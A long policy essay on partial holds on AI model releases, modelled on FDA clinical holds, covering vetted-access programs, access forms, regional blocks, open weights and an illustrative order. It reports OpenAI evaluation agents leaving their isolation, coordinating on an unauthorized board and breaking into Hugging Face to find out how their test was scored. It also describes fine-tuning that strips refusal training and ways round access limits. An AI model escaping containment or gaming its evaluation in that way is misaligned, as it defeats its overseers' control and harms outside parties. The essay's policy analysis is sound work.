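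The ability that the safeguard blocks also grows with each new model. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, each had to take control of part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that it completed. Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

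Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways, because it had no security staff to respond and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The comparison between models is still informative, and it means that a safeguard with the same failure rate protects against less harm with each release. This differs from a dose cap, which the FDA can leave unchanged for a year because the drug does not become stronger in that time.

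## Holding back some users, forms of access or regions

Safeguards often can't distinguish defenders from attackers. A developer can avoid part of that problem by deciding in advance who may use a model, how they can access it, or which countries it is offered in. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted their strongest models for finding security flaws in some of these ways, mostly without a government order.

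### Who gets past OpenAI's checks

Through its Daybreak program, OpenAI gives security workers help that its models refuse to give other people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The program now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking that a fix works. Red adds authorized attacks, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems and report how they did it.

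What each tier unlocks depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Everyone else | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

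The first two rows are the most relevant to a partial hold. Blue users get extra help from GPT-6 Sol but not from its successor, so OpenAI does not automatically extend a tier to each new release.

An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, turn on stricter account security, register a physical security key (a small device needed to sign in) and then verify their identity. Red is for organizations, and those approved for GPT-6 Cyber must use it only from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can improve security for others. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

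The key makes a stolen password useless, but it doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions. For that, OpenAI relies on the review of the applicant and the safeguards that remain after approval. OpenAI also forbids approved users from reselling their access or building it into products for their own customers, because it would then no longer know who was making the requests.

OpenAI can withdraw access quickly. Someone who turns off the stricter account security can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity and apply again. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologized, and invited the users to reapply. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone unsuitable.

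Applicants who are refused AI access learn less about the reasons than drug sponsors do. The FDA has to give a sponsor written reasons for a hold, but OpenAI's support staff can't describe the checks behind a failed verification or override the result. Some secrecy makes sense, since a criminal could use the details to prepare a better application, but it also leaves an honest researcher with no way to find out what went wrong.

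### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April 2026. It gave access to about 50 organizations under Project Glasswing, a program for securing widely used software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic chose them largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

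This small group of first partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Mythos Preview also flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it estimated to be serious. People had checked 1,752 of these, and Anthropic reports that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic has an interest in reporting impressive figures, but independent security firms did most of the checking.

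By June, Anthropic thought that finding flaws had become faster than the human work of verifying them, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and repairing them. This is a good argument for a restricted start, because ten times as many users would have found more flaws without getting them repaired ten times as fast. But Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations would eventually need such tools. Even if only 200,000 do, the first 200 partners were 0.1% of them.

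*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got past the limits on access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access, and information about Anthropic's past practices exposed in an earlier breach, to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating the report, which concerned a supplier's systems.

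Checks on the partner companies would not have prevented this, because the way in was through Anthropic's own contractor. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The arithmetic supports him:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance that one person leaks)^(number of people)

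Suppose 20 people at each partner can use the model, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing on access during the year. The chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 partners and 86% with 200. The developer can still limit the damage by spotting strange use and closing the account, so monitoring matters as much as vetting. Lindner took the incident as proof that China already had the model, but the report doesn't support that.

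Anthropic has since opened a more regular route to access, with verification programs through which security teams and life scientists can apply to use *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later model. By default the company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers can't let an outside company store their data, so Anthropic is developing a way to run its automatic monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

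### Two boundaries around Gemini 4 Argon

Google opened its Fairwind Program for governments and other trusted defenders on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 participating partners. Public agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software came first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organization's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams and must track which employees use the model and how.

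At the end of September, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and offered it first to defenders in Fairwind. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders would also get a version without cyber guardrails. Google wanted to use early testers' comments to adjust the ordinary version's safeguards before releasing it more widely.

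The wider release came within two weeks. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Argon as generally available from 13 October, while Argon Cyber Permissive, the version for defenders, is still restricted to the Fairwind allowlist. So Google briefly held the whole model back from nearly everyone, and is holding back one version with no set end date. An authority could do the same. The short hold gives people time to test the safeguards, and the longer one makes sense because some users will never need the version it holds back.

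Google's cloud service also sells Anthropic's models, and since September it has offered a preview of Anthropic's verification program, which lifts some restrictions for approved organizations. An order about a class of users would therefore have to work at every company that sells the model, and a criminal might look for the one with the weakest checks.

### Patients risk their own health

These programs resemble enrollment in a trial, in that someone sets criteria, examines applicants and admits a few people before everyone else. But a participant in a drug trial bears most of the drug's risk and has agreed to do so, whereas a person who uses a model to break into a hospital's network endangers patients who never agreed to the risk.

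This changes how much harm a mistake can do. If a trial wrongly admits someone with a weak liver, that person may be badly hurt, but the other participants are no worse off. A criminal wrongly given a Red account could attack a hundred companies. The criminal also has a strong reason to lie on the application, whereas a patient who hides a liver disease mainly endangers himself. A blood test may detect the disease even if the patient hides it, but no comparable test can detect an applicant's intentions.

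The case for letting current users continue is also weaker than the case for continuing to treat patients who are benefiting from a drug. If an authority froze new accounts and left existing ones alone, defenders could keep working, but so could any attacker who already had access. The authority would have to check the existing accounts again, as OpenAI did after its verification fault. Cutting off an account stops further requests, but the user still knows about any flaws the model has already found.

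Excluding a company from an AI release can also affect people who never use the model. A patient who can't join a drug trial may miss a treatment, but a small software company that can't get Mythos may leave flaws in a product that thousands of others use. In its first weeks with Argon, the Google-owned security company Wiz reportedly found a critical flaw that earlier models had missed, in software that hospitals around the world rely on. One defender's access can protect many people, which is a reason to add users faster than a drug trial would add patients.

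### App, interface, fine-tuning and weights

An authority could also leave the list of users alone and restrict how they reach the model. The main forms of access differ in how much control the developer keeps:

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer can still do | Main route for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Type requests and use the tools provided | Filter, log, slow down or close the account | Jailbreaks, shared or false accounts |
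| Programming interface | Send requests automatically and attach other software | Filter, log or close the account | Customers who pass on access to strangers |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Change the model's behavior with further training | Inspect the training data, filter the answers, delete the copy | Training data that looks harmless |
| Open weights | Copy, run and alter the whole model | Almost nothing | None needed |

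A programming interface is riskier than an app mainly because its use can be automated. A person typing questions may try a few dozen in an evening, but a program can send thousands and feed each answer into the next attempt. The developer also knows less about who is asking, because its customer may be a company with a million users of its own.

OpenAI already sets some limits by form of access. An approved Red organization can get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra through the newer of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, but the same request through the older one meets the standard safeguards. The organization also has to name the setting in the request, or the standard safeguards apply. OpenAI's servers can detect which interface a request came through, so these rules are easy to enforce and work much better than a check on nationality.

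In fine-tuning, a customer supplies examples or a way of scoring answers, which the developer's servers use to train a copy of the model. This can undo refusal training. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and developers have since added checks on training data, but fine-tuning is still a normal product. Since September, Google Cloud has offered a preview that lets customers tune Gemini models with reward code they write themselves.

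A hold on fine-tuning alone would make sense if the danger were that further training could remove a safeguard. Most users would notice no difference. Companies that need a specialized version of the model would be unable to train one, though detailed instructions in each request could often meet part of that need.

#### Why a hold on open weights has to come first

A hold can still work after release with the other three forms of access, because the model stays on the developer's servers. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody has a list of the copies. An authority could order websites to take the files down, which would slow new users trying to get them, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

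Limiting the download to approved people isn't dependable either. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy online for anybody to download. Anthropic could in principle shut out the unauthorized users of Mythos Preview, because they needed Anthropic's servers to run the model, but Meta had no way to shut out people who had downloaded the LLaMA weights.

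Published weights are even harder to control than an irreversible treatment like nex-z, because anyone with a copy can make more. An authority can't extend a hold to weights that have already been published. If it is unsure about a model, it therefore has good reason to hold the weights but allow hosted access, then decide about the weights after seeing what users do with the hosted version.

Such a hold prevents some legitimate uses. A clinic that may not send patient records to an outside company needs a model that runs on its own machines, and many researchers study models by examining or altering the weights. The hold may also protect people for only a limited time. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes its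 model's weights in March, a hold on a rival's equally capable model would prevent little after that. The hold can still be valuable before then if defenders use the time to repair software.

### A release hold doesn't stop tests or internal use

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

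METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test scored the agents' work, rather than stealing the answers.

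No restriction on users, interfaces or countries would have prevented this, because no customer was involved. An order might even add to the risk, since a developer that can't release a model may spend the extra months testing it and using it internally. Companies already use new models before releasing them widely. According to Help Net Security, Google's own Argon agents changed how its data centers use memory, and freed more than 300 tebibytes of it, before most customers could try the model.

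A clinical hold, by contrast, is an order about testing a drug. A hold on an AI release is closer to refusing permission to sell the drug. The AI equivalent of a clinical hold would restrict the conditions of testing. For example, it could require that agents in a cyber evaluation have no connection to the internet, or bar the most capable agents from running unattended.

### What Italy's blocks did

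A country can try to block a model altogether. Developers usually enforce such a block by checking a user's internet address, phone number or payment card, and app stores can remove an app from their national listings. A user can often get around the address check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country.

Italy tried this first. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing that data, so it blocked the service there. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of data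 for training, and an age check.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around blocks rose significantly, according to data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

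A later analysis by the same two economists makes the first result less clear. They studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. The evidence of evasion is therefore more useful here than the fall in output. People started searching for ways around the block within days, though the search data don't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users found one.

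In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had claimed, in reply to the Garante's questions, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, which the Garante found wholly insufficient. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it for a time. OpenAI had cooperated with the Garante in 2023, and the difference shows that a regional block depends heavily on the developer having something to lose in the region.

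DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so anyone in Italy could run it on their own machine or use it through another company. Such access has since grown, and Google's cloud service began offering the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026. This may be acceptable to the Garante, because people who use the model on another company's servers don't send data to DeepSeek. If the Garante had instead been worried about what the model could do, the order would have achieved very little.

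### Harms that stay in one place, and harms that cross borders

A regional hold works best against a harm that happens where the user is, such as unlawful use of personal data, because the developer doesn't collect conversations from Italians who stay off the service. But a block doesn't remove the data the developer already collected for training.

Cyberattacks are a very poor fit. A criminal in another country can use the model there and attack a hospital in Milan. Leakage, the share of the harm that happens despite the hold, is roughly:

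leakage = 1 − (share of the harm that comes from users inside the region × share of those users whom the block stops)

Suppose the block stops 90% of users in Italy. If all the harm comes from those users' own use of the service, leakage is 10%. Suppose instead that 2% of the attacks on Italian hospitals come from people in Italy, and that half of those people use a VPN to get around the block. The block then stops 1% of the attacks, and leakage is 99%. Italian hospitals would also lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, so they might end up less safe.

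A country that hosts the developer has more influence than one that only hosts its users. The US order on Fable 5 affected people everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. By contrast, the European Commission can restrict a model only in the EU market.

#### Sorting countries into tiers

The United States came close to a worldwide system of regional holds. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost nothing, and most of the world was in between. The controls on weights covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few or no models had reached at the time.

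The rule exempted open weights. For closed models, it restricted moving the weights but not using the model, so a person in a restricted country could still use a model that ran on servers in the United States. This was sensible if the main fear was that a rival government would copy the model and remove its safeguards, but it would have done little to stop a criminal from misusing the model through an ordinary account.

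Nobody knows how well the tiers would have worked. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the department announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department barred foreigners from Fable 5 without distinguishing between allies and enemies.

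Other regional limits have come from the developers. Meta's 2024 license for its Llama 3.2 models didn't give people and companies based in the European Union the rights to the versions that handle images, although they could still use products that others had built on them. A license like this may deter a large company, but it can't stop an individual from downloading a copy. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region because of its current requirements for verifying identity and eligibility. Location is used here as a proxy for whether OpenAI can check an applicant, so even well-qualified defenders in an excluded region can't get access.

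Excluding foreign defenders can also harm people at home when they rely on the same software. Four days after the Commerce Department allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again in June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad. Many of the organizations that joined Glasswing that month maintain software that other countries depend on. If a Korean company can't find a flaw in its own code, a Chicago hospital that runs the same program is equally open to attack.

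## What an order for a partial AI release hold would need to say

The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June did not give Anthropic a specific reason for the restriction or a way to end it. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that House members from both parties wrote to the administration within a week, asking why it had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same. An FDA hold letter must state the reasons for the hold and the steps that would resolve it, so it is a useful starting point for drafting a better order.

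### An illustrative order

The order below is an illustration, and its developer, models and figures are invented. Larch 2 is a general-purpose model that its developer has offered for a month through an app and a programming interface. Government testers ask it to turn known software flaws into working exploits. When they connect it through the interface to a machine that runs code, it succeeds in 62 of 100 trials. In the app, which can't run code, it succeeds in 11. Larch 1, the developer's previous model, succeeds in 9 trials through the interface, and nobody has linked it to a serious attack in its year on the market.

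| Field | FDA practice | Order for Larch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The order identifies the studies it covers | Larch 2, build 2.0.3, and any copy the developer makes from it by further training |
| Danger | A ground for the hold, such as unreasonable risk | Help with writing working exploits |
| Part on hold | A trial, or part of one | The programming interface and fine-tuning, for accounts outside the vetted security tier; publication of the weights, for everyone; worldwide |
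| What may continue | Other trials, or other parts of the same one | The app for everyone; the interface for vetted security teams; Larch 1 in every form |
| Finding | Specific reasons in writing | 62 successes in 100 trials through the interface, against 9 for Larch 1 |
| Evidence that would lift the hold | Steps the sponsor must take | A new safeguard lets through at most one working exploit in 300 fresh attempts by outside testers |
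| Other complaints | Labeled as nonhold issues | The app's age check is weak, but fixing it is not a condition for lifting the hold |
| Deadlines | Written reasons within 30 days; an answer within 30 days of a complete response | Order on 6 April; full reasons by 9 April; an answer within 10 days of a complete response |
| Expiry | None | 5 July, except for the weights |
| Who can widen the hold | The division director | The agency's director, at once, for 14 days; a court must approve anything longer |
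| When to widen it | No fixed trigger | More than 20 successes in 100 trials in the app, or a confirmed attack that used the app |
| Existing users | Participants come off the drug unless the FDA permits otherwise | Interface customers outside the vetted tier move to Larch 1 within 24 hours; those who can't may ask for an exception and get an answer within 5 days |

The danger is exploit writing, but the order restricts a form of access because the developer can identify how a request arrived much more reliably than what it is for. Ordinary programmers therefore lose access to Larch 2 through the interface, although most of them have never written an exploit. A patient attacker could still get around the restriction by asking the app for code, running it on another machine and pasting the error messages back into the app. This would be slow but possible, so the order states in advance what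 would trigger a wider hold.

The order covers copies of the model because a developer can change it without building a new one. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that cheap training after the main run can alter what a model does. The FDA's partial holds on trials that have not started suggest a further clause that would also keep Larch 2.1 off the interface until testers had repeated their trials on it.

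#### The finding and the test for lifting the hold

The order should compare what the model can do with what attackers can already get elsewhere, since a model's ability to write an exploit matters much less if they can get the same one without it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that takes this into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in capability counts most, and a zero on that measure means that existing tools or models do as well.

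This scale could have clarified the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic's defense was that other models could write the same exploit. But the draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the forum advises against relying on it yet. The companies most likely to receive a hold also helped found the forum, so an authority would also want its own tests. Because the comparison changes as other models improve, an order should name the models compared and the date of the comparison.

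In setting the test for lifting the hold, the authority has to balance the risk of passing a weak safeguard against the risk of rejecting a good one. Suppose it wants a safeguard that fails in fewer than 1% of attempts. If it lifts the hold only when none of 300 attempts succeeds, a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰), but one that fails only once in 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of being rejected. If the authority tolerates one success, as in the Larch 2 order, the better safeguard passes 96% of the time, but the weaker one's chance of passing rises to 20%. The authority should choose the rule before it sees any results. These figures assume independent attempts, but real attackers learn from their failures, so the testers should be free to do the same.

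#### Deadlines, and what happens when the authority misses one

The FDA's 30-day periods are long for software. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *What Should Be Done* that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review for acute threats. A temporary order could follow, with independent validation and a written decision within 30 days.

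An FDA hold stays in force if the agency misses its deadline. Rasser wants AI orders to lapse instead, and the government to bear the burden of proof throughout. De Mooy similarly wants a release to go ahead when the time for pre-release review runs out, unless the government invokes a defined legal power. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* prefers the FDA's approval process, which requires the developer to prove that the product is safe and effective.

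An expiry date gives a slow agency a reason to hurry, but it could also let a dangerous ability go on sale because, for instance, two reviewers were ill. The Larch 2 order therefore sets an expiry date for the hold on the interface but not for the hold on the weights. If the interface hold lapses, the authority can impose another the next day, provided it still has grounds, whereas publication of the weights would be irreversible.

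#### Widening the order, and the people already using the model

An official who can widen an order alone can also misuse that power. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency might have to ask a court for any restriction on a model. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The 14-day limit in the Larch 2 order follows this idea. An order given by telephone also needs a record, and the FDA's drug center has its staff file a memorandum of the call.

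Existing users need more attention than they got in June. De Mooy describes Anthropic customers discovering without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a critical supplier. Moving to Larch 1 will only slightly inconvenience most interface customers, but a hospital that uses Larch 2 to sort urgent messages may need more than a day to check that the older model does this safely. An exception for that hospital adds little risk if the developer knows who is sending the requests and can watch for misuse.

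### A simple test of scope

To decide how much of a release to hold, an authority could compare three options in the same units. Br is the benefit of the part it would release, and Bh is the benefit of the part it would hold. H is the harm if everything goes out. L is the leakage, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of running the hold. The scores are:

full hold = 0

partial hold = Br − L × H − C

full release = Br + Bh − H

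Suppose Br is 10, Bh is 2 and C is 1. The best option then depends on the harm and the leakage:

| Harm (H) | Leakage (L) | Partial hold | Full release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 9 | Full release |
| 20 | 0.1 | 7 | −8 | Partial hold |
| 20 | 0.5 | −1 | −8 | Full hold |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4 | −88 | Partial hold |
| 100 | 0.1 | −1 | −88 | Full hold |

A partial hold beats a full one only when L, the share of the harm it lets through, is below (Br − C) ÷ H. That limit is 0.45 for a harm of 20 and 0.09 for a harm of 100, so a hold that lets through a tenth of the harm is good enough for a moderate danger but not for a very serious one.

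A partial hold beats full release only if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up plus the cost of running it. Some holds that look cautious fail this test. When most attackers are abroad, a block in one country might have a leakage of 0.99. With a harm of 20, it would score −10.8. That is worse than releasing everything, because the country loses the benefit of the held part and prevents almost none of the harm.

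The test's main weakness is that nobody knows L and H well. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, noted two weeks after the order on Fable 5 that the exact severity of the flaw was still contested. Leakage is no easier to estimate, because it depends on jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

Averages can mislead here too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm is 20 and the leakage 0.1, and a 10% chance that the harm is 100 and the leakage 0.6, because a more powerful ability attracts more determined attackers. The averages are 28 for harm and 0.15 for leakage. An authority that put those averages into the formula would give the partial hold a score of 4.8, but its expected score is only 1.2, because leakage is highest when harm is highest.

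The sum also leaves out changes over time. Leakage grows as people share ways around a safeguard, and the harm may shrink as defenders repair their software or rivals release equally capable models. The sum doesn't show who gains and who loses, either. Scoring a full hold as 0 assumes that it leaves people where they were before the release, but customers who have reorganized their work around a model are worse off than that when it is taken away.

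### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Most of the literature on drug-style regulation of AI is about whether to approve a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safe before sale* (2023), drew lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?*, argues that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier models, after some preparatory steps.

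The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether to create a new agency. It thought the FDA's methods would carry over best to particular applications, where someone can test whether a product is safe and works. It doubted that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying general model in advance.

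This objection is weaker against a partial hold. The authority in the Larch 2 case has to show one danger in one form of access, without listing everything else that might go wrong. The institute also found that the FDA's power is greatest before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterward. An authority would therefore do better to impose a partial hold before release, when the developer has most reason to cooperate.

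The companies' own proposals differ over who could stop a release:

- OpenAI proposed an evaluator that can't block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what this system would need to function does not yet exist.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory tests like those for aircraft. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes him as saying that the release of models that fall short should be "blocked or reversed".
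- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the developers and backed by the US government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, review would be voluntary at first, but frontier models might later have to pass before release in the United States.

Anthropic's framework also mentions restricting the use of a model already on the market, or access to it, which is narrower than blocking the whole model. But it reserves this remedy for extreme cases. A lesser remedy would stop the developer from releasing any more covered models until it had corrected its violations. The FDA, by contrast, would usually regard the narrower order as the milder one.

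None of these proposals appears to take the partial clinical hold as its model, though De Mooy's and Rasser's come close. De Mooy would require every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The developer would get written reasons, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. Rasser would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a patch and monitoring, and a moderate increase in misuse risk might lead to conditional deployment.

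*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar limits on access. People would get access to the most capable systems according to their need and responsibility, and only through hosted services that identify users, keep logs and can revoke access. It also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, so no part of such a system could be released.

Congress has adopted none of these plans. Amodei published another appeal on 30 November, proposing five groups of rules for frontier developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes his proposals as poorly received outside Anthropic.

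### Arguments for holding only part

The simplest argument for a partial hold is that it would be proportionate. Rasser worries that every unpredictable interruption pushes customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly capable. If the government had held back only the dangerous kind of help in June, most customers would have had no reason to look elsewhere.

But a partial hold can have nearly the same effect as a full one. The temporary limit on GPT-5.6 shut out almost every potential customer. Ball objected that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred companies. How much an order releases therefore matters more than whether it counts as partial.

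A regulator that can impose a partial hold may also act sooner. Suppose it isn't sure that a danger is real, and uses the figures from the scope test with a harm of 20. If it can only hold or release the whole model, it should hold the model when the chance of danger is above 60%. If it can also impose a partial hold with a leakage of 0.1, it should act once the chance is above 17%. Between 17% and 60%, a regulator without the partial option would release the whole model.

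The same readiness could lead to careless orders. De Mooy notes that about 100 organizations had access to restricted models under the government's informal process, which had no published criteria for choosing them. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability. Anthropic's framework would limit the agency to specified violations and require it to treat equally capable models alike. These limits are sensible, but an agency that could act only on a list of known violations might be unable to act against a new kind of danger.

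A partial release also lets developers learn from use, which a total hold would prevent. Ball thinks developers can work out what good safeguards look like only through experience with large numbers of users. For example, Anthropic's guardrails on Fable 5 were very strict at launch, and he expected the company to learn from real use where it could safely relax them.

The released part provides only limited evidence about the part on hold, however. A million people using Larch 2 in the app can show how often its safeguards annoy them, but little about what attackers would do through the interface. Vetted security teams can supply some of that evidence, just as closely watched patients on a disputed dose can help the FDA decide about new patients. But the teams are a poor guide to how criminals would behave, because they aren't trying to hide what they are doing.

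### Arguments against, and what an order can do about them

Customers may wrongly take a partial hold on one ability as a sign that experts have examined the rest of the model and found it safe. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that their models have completed the government's 30-day review. The authority can reduce this problem by listing in the order what the testers examined and stating that it has made no finding about anything else. Many customers will never read the order, so the developer should also be barred from calling the released part government-approved.

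Disputes over the boundary are also likely. If Anthropic blocks a security worker's harmless request as a precaution because it falls within the safety margin, the worker will think the boundary is in the wrong place, and may be right.

The scope test gives a rough way to judge such a complaint. Suppose a wider margin halves the leakage from 0.1 to 0.05 but lowers the benefit of the released part from 10 to 9. With a harm of 20, the partial hold scores 7 with either margin. With a harm of 100, the wider margin raises its score from −1 to 3. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, but this is easier to justify when the danger is very serious. A full hold avoids this dispute, but the authority still has to decide questions such as whether a retrained copy counts as the same model.

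An AI authority will also face pressure to choose the narrower order. A developer loses less money under a partial hold and can offer one as a compromise before the evidence is in. AI Now thinks the FDA has weakened its own position by relying on industry fees and having to account for its budget to the companies that pay them. It also describes staff moving between the agency and industry as a persistent problem. The FDA's first hold on pacritinib proved too narrow within days, though nothing in the public record suggests lobbying was the cause. An AI authority could also issue too narrow an order in good faith, and then face a developer determined to stop it from being widened.

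The authority should write down the next wider order it considered and why it rejected it, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning. It should also set the trigger for widening the hold before anyone knows whether the developer will meet it. Under the Larch 2 order, 21 successful trials in the app would trigger the wider hold, even if the timing were inconvenient.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A partial hold could have this effect if only large companies could afford the identity checks and monitoring that vetted access requires. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.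 These thresholds would spare small companies the cost, but they would also exempt any small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

Other critics reject licensing altogether. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who think an FDA for algorithms would lead to technological stagnation. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that licensing would concentrate too much power. A partial hold helps with the variety of risks, since each order deals with one danger. But it may make the concentration of power worse, because an official who can admit some users and exclude others has more ways to reward friends than one who can only stop a model for everyone.

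The shortage of expert staff is probably the hardest objection to answer. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Ball wrote in June that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience, and that officials had fired a new head of the government's testing center within days of hiring him. A partial hold needs more expertise than a full one, because only skilled testers could discover that Larch 2 is dangerous through the interface but about as safe as its predecessor in the app.

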